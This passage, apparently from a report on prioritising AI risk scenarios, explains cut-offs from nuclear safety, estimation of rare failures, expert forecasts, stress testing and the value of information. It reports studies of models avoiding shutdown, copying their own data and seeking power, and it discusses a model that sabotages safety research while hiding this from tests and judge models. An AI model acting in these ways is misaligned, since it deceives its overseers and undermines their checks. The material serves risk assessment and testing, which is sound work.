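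Engineers can **group scenarios before applying the cut-off**. In NEI's method, analysts add up the frequencies in each family of similar sequences before assigning the family to a band. The IAEA likewise recommends reducing the list to a limited number of cases that cover the rest. If the AI team did this, the 2,000 variants would become one family with a probability of one in 1,000, and C would be back on the list.

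The Department of Energy's safety analysis, *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, describes screening individual features, events and processes first, then forming scenario classes and screening those. Using broad classes doesn't recover an event that was dropped in the first step, so analysts who define events too narrowly at the start can still lose a risk by splitting it into pieces that each fall below the cutoff.

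Grouping also depends on judgement. An analyst could argue that attackers with different pathogens need different safeguards and belong in separate families. Engineers therefore also **limit the total probability of the scenarios they drop**. In an NRC example, a factory, a railway, a road and a shipping route near a plant each have a probability of about 10⁻⁷ per year of producing a blast stronger than the plant can withstand. Each might be acceptable alone, but the total is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the reviewer may decide that the plant needs more protection. A later NRC standard for choosing reactor sites repeats the example. The IAEA similarly requires that accidents ruled out partly on the basis of probability together stay within any overall target for large or early releases.

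A limit on the combined probability of dropped scenarios is hard to evade because splitting a scenario doesn't change its total probability. If the limit is one in 100,000, the AI team can drop F and 19 variants of C. The other 1,981 variants stay on the list, so the team has a good reason to recombine them.

The team could also borrow the convergence check and lower its cut-off step by step. With C split into 2,000 variants, the totals for the scenarios that it keeps are:

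| Cut-off (per year) | Sum of probabilities | Expected harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1111 | 1.71 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1111 | 1.71 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1121 | 6.71 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1121 | 106.71 |

The first step changes nothing, so a team that stopped there would wrongly conclude that its cut-off was safe. The next step restores C, which raises the sum of probabilities by less than 1% but makes the expected harm almost four times as large. The last step restores F and raises the expected harm another sixteenfold.

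Nuclear analysts can add up frequencies because the combinations they count all end in the same outcome, damage to the core. The amount of radioactive material in the plant limits how bad that outcome can be. Scenarios A to F have no common outcome, so the team has to check expected harm as well. The total expected harm may never settle as long as someone can propose a rarer and much larger disaster.

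Engineers also **look just beyond the cut-off for a sudden rise in harm**, known as a *cliff edge*. A flood just below the top of a sea wall may do no damage, but one slightly higher may disable every pump behind it. NEI therefore keeps sequences below 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the results and uses them to confirm that there are no cliff edges. The disk-cleaning agent could have a cliff edge too. With access to its own company's drives, it can destroy one set of records, but if someone also gives it the hosting provider's password, it might destroy the records of thousands of companies. Even if that mistake is very unlikely, the team should check what it could lead to before dropping it.

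### How far the replies go

These precautions deal well with splitting on a single list. Grouping restores C, the limit on the total catches it if grouping fails, and the search for cliff edges finds unlikely scenarios with unusually bad results. The precautions also weaken the objection about the playground paints, because NEI and the IAEA do not treat a risk below the line as zero. That objection applies more strongly to the Yucca Mountain rule, under which a safeguard against an excluded event gets no credit in the assessment, even if it costs nothing.

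The NRC's check covers only the dangers around one site, which leaves open the wider question of whose risks to add up. If 100 sites each had a total just below 10⁻⁷ per year, the yearly chance of an accident at one of them would be almost one in 100,000. That may well be acceptable, but somebody has to judge it for the country as a whole. Lundgren and Stefánsson are right that it is impossible to add up the risks to all people from all future decisions. A regulator can still usefully add up some of them, since it knows how many reactors it has licensed and can tighten the limit as the number grows.

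AI has more developers and changes faster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 developers each release ten models a year and drop 100 scenarios per model, each with a yearly probability of almost one in a million. The dropped scenarios could have a combined probability of up to 30 × 10 × 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 3% per year, even though no developer dropped a scenario that looked likely. A limit on each developer's total would help, but checking the industry's total would require access to every developer's list.

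### Why AI developers' thresholds are different

The capability thresholds that frontier developers publish apply to test scores, not probabilities of harm. A developer that has only a test score therefore cannot compare it with a cut-off of one in a million. Touzet and colleagues describe such scores as inputs to a risk estimate.

Developers could ask experts for probabilities, but the estimates would be very uncertain. If the true probability could be 1,000 times higher, a scenario estimated at one in ten million might belong well above the cut-off. Comparing the 95th percentile of each estimate with the cut-off, as NEI does, would be a sensible precaution, though few AI scenarios would then be dropped.

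There is also no agreed total level of tolerable risk from which to derive a cut-off. The EPA started with one chance in 10,000 over the period it cared about, and aviation derived its one in a billion from a tolerable accident rate. Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerable level of AI risk to policymakers. In one system they suggest, regulators would set the level in advance and compare developers' risk estimates with it. Without such a level, a developer that chose its own cut-off would be deciding how much risk other people should bear.

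Choosing the unit for the limit is another problem. A limit per plant-year works for a reactor that stays in one place for decades. If an AI developer used a limit per model and replaced its model every two months, six models could each meet the limit while the total risk over the year was up to six times the limit. A yearly limit for everything the developer runs would avoid this, but it would have to include older models that customers still use and copies that people have downloaded.

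A developer can still use a cut-off to organise its own work. It could give scenarios below one in a million a short check, like the day spent on F, after grouping them and adding up their probabilities and expected harm. This doesn't require anyone to claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it gives the developer a second chance to notice a mistaken estimate.

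## Estimating probability when the failure has never happened

A team needs a probability to compare a scenario with a cut-off or to calculate its expected harm. Insurers estimate probabilities from past losses, but a team assessing scenarios C to F has no past losses to count. A developer's judgement that a scenario is "plausible" doesn't supply a number either. The team has to rely on the absence of failures, theoretical arguments, expert opinion and, for some scenarios, simulation.

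### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has completed 1,000 jobs without destroying a needed file. If it fails with probability *p* on each job, and the jobs are independent, the chance of *n* clean jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

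After *n* independent trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 clean jobs. If the company then runs 10,000 jobs a month, the record is consistent with up to 30 failures a month. The team would need about three million clean jobs to show that the rate is below one in a million.

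The rule gives even weaker limits when each trial is a year. Capable chatbots have been available to the public since late 2022. Four years without an AI-assisted pandemic rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%. (The approximation 3/*n* is poor for such a small *n* and would give 75%.) Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk, but it would take about 3,000 years without an AI-assisted pandemic to support the figure of one in 1,000 for scenario C.

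The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A thousand jobs on almost identical folders may be closer to one trial than to 1,000, and the count restarts with a new model. The team must also be able to recognise a failure. In scenario D, a model secretly corrupts safety research, so a successful attempt could be recorded as a job without a failure.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

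Analysts without a useful record often argue from theory and arrive at a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such numbers need care. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *X* only on the condition that the argument behind it, *A*, is sound. The full probability has two parts:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

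Suppose an argument gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, one such argument in 1,000 is wrong, and the risk is 10⁻⁴ if this one is wrong:

*P*(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is about 100 times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

An error rate of one in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to calculate doses correctly, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error.

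Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model built from it or the calculations. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy.

According to a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

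Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The same problem arises when using humanity's long history as evidence against extinction scenarios such as F.

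Adding a second, independent argument greatly reduces the chance that the whole case is wrong. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. In the example above, the total risk would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Physicists used three such arguments when they studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce a dangerous black hole. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even three good arguments can't support a number that small, because the chance that all three are wrong is surely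 larger.

One objection is that an unknown error could just as easily make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate close to zero has much more room above it than below. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Someone who wants to raise the estimate for scenario F therefore has to describe how it could happen, as well as point out that the estimate might be wrong.

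In estimates of AI risk, the most likely mistake is often in the evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer puts the risk from a model at one in ten million because the model failed every test of dangerous biological knowledge. If there is a 5% chance that the tests missed what the model can do, and the risk in that case is one in 1,000, the total risk is about one in 20,000. A second argument based on the same tests would not help, because a flaw in the tests would undermine both arguments. It would be more informative to check the tests or find evidence that doesn't depend on them.

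### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They had questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

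The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine. Failure scenarios have the same effect, since analysts have to give them specific steps before studying them. A vivid account of a model altering one particular experiment may seem likelier than the general statement that a model corrupts safety research, although it cannot be. Analysts can check for this error by having different people estimate the probability of each version. If the detailed version gets the higher number, at least one estimate is wrong.

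Breaking a scenario into steps can correct this. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm if it happens. With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the product is 0.001, the figure used for scenario C.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make a real danger look negligible. Ten steps with a probability of one half each have a combined probability of less than one in 1,000, so an analyst can make almost anything seem unlikely by adding steps. The analyst has to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For example, reviewers might normally miss one altered experiment in ten, but a model skilled enough to attempt the sabotage might get past them more than half the time. The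 harm may also happen another way, which needs its own estimate.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute puts regular questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. A catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Here are the median experts' estimates for an AI-related catastrophe:

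| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The estimate differs at least fivefold between the two cases, so a team that uses one of these figures should also record which case it is based on.

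The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher figures for catastrophe when they surveyed 272 experts. The survey ran for three rounds using the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For dangerous AI capabilities alone, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%. Much of the difference comes from the definition, since Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths.

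The definitions don't seem to explain the whole difference, though. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance that the smaller event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives about a 16% chance by 2031. That is below the Delphi panel's 21.5%, even though LEAP's question covered harm from any kind of AI and required far fewer deaths. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from medians and the other is an average, and the Delphi study also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy.

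Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their average. This interval describes uncertainty in the average, and individual experts could disagree much more widely. The difference between the average and the median gives some idea of how widely. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Before a Harvard event on the subject, audience members answered a slightly different version of the question, and their average was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the difference.

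Individual estimates can also be far from a panel's median. McGreevy (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at over 10%. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave a less severe catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

How a team combines expert estimates can matter as much as which experts it asks. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a scenario at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 2.2%. If the team considers each expert equally likely to be right, it should use the average to calculate expected harm, because the median ignores how high the top estimates are. But the average depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate, so the team should find out why that expert disagrees with the others before relying on the average.

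Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes that could show whose estimates are reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of human-level AI, and adds that rewording survey questions can change the answers substantially. A team may get better estimates by asking about individual steps, as Murray and colleagues do. Their experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, and a computer then draws thousands of combinations to show the range of possible totals. But participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were unsure whether superforecasters could judge technical steps, such as how much a model helps with one part of a cyberattack.

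### Searching a simulator for the likeliest failure

For some systems, a team can look for failures in a simulator. Running it at random is slow, since a one-in-a-million failure turns up only once in a million runs on average. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses an algorithm that deliberately makes conditions difficult while favouring conditions that could really occur. The aim is to find the most likely failure rather than just any failure, since almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment.

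The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each moment *t* its state is *s*ₜ, and a *disturbance* *x*ₜ affects what happens next. A disturbance might be a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. The probability model *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) describes how likely each disturbance is. The algorithm tries to solve this problem:

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the run ends in failure

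It learns by reinforcement, which means repeating the actions that have earned it the most reward. The rewards are as follows:

- **During the run:** ln *p*(*x* | *s*) for each disturbance, so unlikely ones cost more. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.
- **If the run ends in failure:** a fixed bonus.
- **If it ends safely:** a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, such as how far apart two aircraft stayed. The algorithm can therefore tell a near miss from a run in which nothing came close to going wrong.

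Lee and colleagues use a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. It chooses *seeds*, numbers that fix the simulator's random events, so it can replay any run without knowing how the system works inside:

1. Start from the beginning of the run. At a point that the search has visited *N* times, try a new random seed if it has tried fewer than *kN*^α seeds there.
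2. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* ÷ *m*). Here *Q* is the average reward that followed the seed, and *m* is the number of times the search has used it. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update *Q* for each choice in the tree, and save the run if its total reward is the highest so far.
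5. Repeat until the time runs out.

The settings *k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85 allow about 25 different seeds at a point that has been visited 100 times, so the search gathers some information about each seed before adding more.

The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These figures are not collision rates, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the search was designed to cause failures. Random sampling found no failures in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

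Several failures involved a pilot's five-second delay in responding. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the system's advice to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system advised all three to climb at the same rate, which kept them at the same height. The developers already knew about that problem and were working on it.

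The team also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. It found 28 among 27,000 saved runs, compared with 39 when it searched for cases in which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not. Separate simulations for the FAA had found that ACAS X reduced the chance of these near collisions by 17% to 54%.

The most likely path to failure is useful to an engineer who wants to fix a problem, but its probability can be much lower than the total probability of failure. If that path has a probability of one in a million and a million other paths have a probability of one in a billion each, the other paths together cause failure one time in 1,000. The result also depends on the model of disturbances. Some of the failures involved sudden, aggressive manoeuvres that were even rarer in reality than in the simulator, which left out the earlier warnings pilots receive about nearby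 traffic.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the method found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods it was compared with. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with a neural network, which found more likely failures with less effort. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a related tree search on language models. It searches for questions similar to those a model has already got wrong, and also searches unexplored areas. It needs a verified answer to each question.

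### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may answer it the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to predict failures that have not yet appeared. For each test question, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even for a question the model would almost always refuse.

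The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, then look only at the questions with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If one question in *n* has a score of at least ψ, then for large *n*:

ln(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

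The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. An invented example shows what this means. Write each probability as 10 to a negative power. If the power shrinks from 6 to 4 when the number of questions grows tenfold, the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
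|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ ≈ 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ ≈ 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹ ≈ 6.5% | Forecast |

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mainly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings, with samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

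Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's own data elsewhere. They varied the model's background instructions rather than the questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

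Small risks add up across many questions, so at least one harmful answer can be likely even when no single question looks dangerous.

Measuring the small probabilities directly takes a lot of sampling. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, studied a narrower problem. They estimated how often randomly generated inputs would lead a small model to produce one particular word or word fragment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a given question. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that misbehaves more often, then correct for the change:

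estimated probability = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

Here *x* is an answer from the altered model, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if another AI model classifies it as harmful and 0 if not. The original model would give that answer with probability *p*(*x*), and the altered one with probability *q*(*x*). If a tenth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁴. This technique, *importance sampling*, matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

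The same work shows how misleading it can be to test each question only once. When the team asked the model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one question, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed to get around the model's safeguards.

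That sensitivity is a problem for forecasting because Jones and colleagues assume that future questions will resemble the test questions, while attackers will look for different ones. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases in the rest. The predictions were good, but both parts came from the same set. Their technique also requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single answers from fairly small models that don't reason step by step before answering.

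### Which scenarios these methods reach

Simulation and sampling both require a way to produce many trials and a test that recognises failure. The six invented scenarios differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions:

| | What a team could simulate or sample | What it would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A: an agent wipes a company's records | The agent's work in a copy of the company's systems | How closely the copy matches real use |
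| B: attackers strike a power grid | Whether the model gives useful help | How many attackers try, and how skilled they are |
| C: someone helps cause a pandemic | Whether the model gives dangerous instructions | Whether anyone can carry them out, and how far the disease spreads |
| D: a model corrupts safety research | The model's choices when a test lets it cheat | Whether it acts differently outside tests |
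| E: several firms' agents crash a market | Agents trading with one another in a simulated market | Which agents firms will use, and how traders will react |
| F: a speculative chain ends in extinction | Nothing, until someone describes the steps | Nearly everything |

The methods work best for A, where the team could run the agent millions of times and check whether the files survive. For D, a capable model might recognise the test or hide the sabotage from whoever checks its work. A sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade the model that judges its answers, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge, and more samples would not correct that error.

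For B and C, sampling can measure one step of the scenario. Suppose the team estimates the chance that a model gives dangerous instructions to within a factor of ten, but its estimate of the chance that someone could use them may be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The combined estimate could then be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Even perfect sampling would only reduce that to 1,000, so the team might do better to spend its next month studying whether people could carry out the instructions.

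## Whether analysis would help: tractability and the value of information

A month spent studying whether people could carry out a model's instructions might greatly improve the estimate for scenario C. But the study would change nothing if the developer would block those instructions regardless of the result. Ranking scenarios by probability and harm doesn't reflect this, because it leaves out what anyone would do with the results.

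### What information is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before a decision, compared with deciding without it. Suppose someone has to choose an option *a* and does not know some fact *x*. If *u*(*a*, *x*) is how good the result would be, then:

value of information = E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *x*)] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *x*)]

E means the average over the possible values of *x*, weighted by probability. In the first term the person learns *x* and then picks the best option, while in the second they pick before learning *x*. If the same option is best whatever *x* is, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

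For example, a company that uses the disk-cleaning agent can buy a disconnected backup system for $3 million a year or do without one. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is risky, in which case lost records would cost an average of $10 million a year without the backup. If the agent is safe, there are no losses. (These figures are invented.)

| Cost in $ million a year | Agent is risky (20%) | Agent is safe (80%) | Average |
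|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the backup | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Do without | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Find out first, then choose | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Without more information, the company should not buy the backup. Finding out first whether the agent is risky would save it 2 − 0.6 = $1.4 million a year on average, so that is the most it should pay to find out. If the backup cost $12 million, the company wouldn't buy it even for a risky agent, so the information would be worthless.

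The $1.4 million assumes perfect information, and a real test would be worth less. A test that flags 80% of risky agents and 10% of safe ones would be worth $0.88 million. A test that flags 50% of risky agents and 30% of safe ones would be worth nothing. A warning from it would raise the chance that the agent is risky from 20% to 29%, and the average loss without the backup to $2.9 million. That is still less than the price of the backup, so the company wouldn't buy it whatever the result.

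*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) examines Switzerland's comparison of three sites for storing nuclear waste. One criterion was the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some geological uncertainties could change that chance a great deal without changing which site was best. Others had less effect on the chance but were more likely to change the choice of site, and the paper recommends studying those.

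Murray and colleagues also want assessors to run the experiments with the highest value of information, but they describe these as the ones that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. That is a looser standard, and the company's worse test might have met it. However, one way they saved effort fits the stricter definition. They didn't ask experts how much AI would help with a step if attackers already had more than an 85% chance of completing it without AI, because the answer could hardly matter.

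### Harm averted per month of work

A team with six scenarios is unlikely to have the figures for a full calculation, but it can estimate each scenario's *tractability*, which is how much an analysis and the resulting action could reduce the risk for a given effort. This requires two more columns, one for the share of the expected harm that an analysis should avert and one for the months of work it would take.

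The share combines several guesses. For scenario D, the team might think there is a 75% chance that the analysis finds a useful precaution and an 80% chance that the developer then adopts it, and that the precaution would halve the risk. The share is then 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. Here are invented figures for all six:

| | Scenario | Expected harm ($ billion a year) | Share averted | Analyst-months | Harm averted per month of work ($ billion a year) |
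|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An agent wipes a company's records | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| B | Attackers strike a power grid | 0.5 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.004 |
| C | Someone helps cause a pandemic | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| D | A model corrupts safety research | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.06 |
| E | Several firms' agents crash a market | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.01 |
| F | A speculative chain ends in extinction | 100 | 0.00001 | 5 | 0.0002 |

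The team picks D, C and E. The months in the table are plausible for careful work, since Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete one risk model.

Ranking by harm averted per month can lead a team to choose a worse set of scenarios when the budget is tight. With ten months, a team working down the list would take D, have too little time left for C, and fill the remainder with E and A. The three together would avert $0.345 billion a year, while C alone would take the same ten months and avert $0.5 billion. With only a few scenarios, a team can easily compare the possible combinations directly.

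F ranks first by expected harm but last here, because the team thinks an analysis would avert only 1/100,000 of its harm. If the share were 1/2,000, F would tie with E. Nobody could tell those two shares apart for a scenario without definite steps, so F's last place depends on a guess as much as its first place did.

Scenario C looks like a much safer choice, but the rules that favour it aren't independent, because they all use the same invented probability and harm for C. Every rule so far that takes account of harm has selected C, and ranking by probability alone leaves it tied with D for the last available place. Under expected harm, C would lose its place if its figure were more than ten times too high. The margin is also tenfold for harm averted per month, but only fivefold for harm alone. Harm averted per month combines four estimates, so if each made C look twice as good as it should,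 the combined error would be sixteenfold and C would drop out. The agreement between the rules is therefore a reason to check C's figures first, and a real team would need evidence for those figures before relying on the agreement.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders, especially in the effective altruism movement, often use a related rule to choose between causes. They consider a problem's importance, its tractability and its *neglectedness*, or how little work other people are doing on it. In one common version, the three factors multiply:

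good done per extra month = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more work) × (% more work ÷ extra month)

The factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose analysts worldwide already spend 200 months a year on C and ten on D, and 1% more work would avert 0.1% of the harm from either. An extra month on C is 0.5% more work and averts 0.05% of C's expected annual harm of $5 billion, or $2.5 million a year. An extra month on D is 10% more work and averts 1% of D's $1 billion, or $10 million a year. The extra month therefore averts four times as much harm if spent on D, although D's expected harm is a fifth of C's.

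Neglect can be a reason to study a problem, because the first people to study it usually make the easiest discoveries. But if a team needs a year to build a simulator before it can learn anything, it may achieve nothing in the first month. A problem may also be neglected because others looked at it and found nothing useful to do. And a team that has already estimated how much harm its next month of work would avert shouldn't add a bonus for neglectedness, because the estimate should already allow for what others have done.

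### Studying several catastrophes together

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the value of information to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so he avoids putting a price on one. He measures how much each precaution reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar, and asks how much research could cost before it stopped being worthwhile:

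value of research = E[*c*ᵇ × (Δ*p*ᵃ ÷ Δ*p*ᵇ) − *c*ᵃ]

Here *c* is the cost of the best precaution, Δ*p* is the reduction in probability it brings, and the letters *b* and *a* mean before and after the research. Suppose the best known precaution costs $100 million and cuts the probability by one in a million, and research reveals another that also costs $100 million but cuts it by three in a million. The research is worth 100 × 3 − 100 = $200 million. If the research cost that much, it and the new precaution together would be exactly as cost-effective as the old precaution.

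Barrett compared two precautions. Tracking asteroids and diverting dangerous ones would cost $7.5 billion, while storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1,800 billion. Food would also help people survive a nuclear war, so the result depended on whether the analysis included one:

| | Chance that food is the more cost-effective choice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war included | 80% | $2 billion |
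| Nuclear war left out | 0.1% | $400 million |

Barrett offers these figures only as an illustration, and the model leaves out pandemics, in which stored food might also help. Even so, the example shows a weakness in the team's table, which scores each scenario separately. One study of the limits on what agents may do, for instance, could help with both A and D.

Barrett's formula can also give research a positive value even when the research doesn't change which precaution is best. By the usual definition, such research is worth nothing unless it leads someone to change how much they spend on the precaution or how they use it.

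### Which parts of a reactor matter most

A nuclear risk model can contain thousands of possible faults, so engineers use *importance measures* to find the ones that matter most. Let *R* be the total risk, *R*₀ the risk if a particular fault could never happen, and *R*₁ the risk if it were certain to happen. Two common measures are:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ *R*

risk achievement worth = *R*₁ ÷ *R*

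The first is the share of today's risk that involves the fault. The second, risk achievement worth, is how many times higher the risk would be if the protection against that fault failed completely. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk achievement worth for deciding which parts most need reliable upkeep.

The disk-cleaning agent shows how the measures differ. The company loses its accounts if the drive fails, the agent has mislabelled the backups and the employee has approved the deletion unread. It also loses them if someone with the administrator's password wipes everything. With invented probabilities, *R* = (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5) + 0.0001 = 0.0006 a year:

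| Fault | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth | Uncertainty importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
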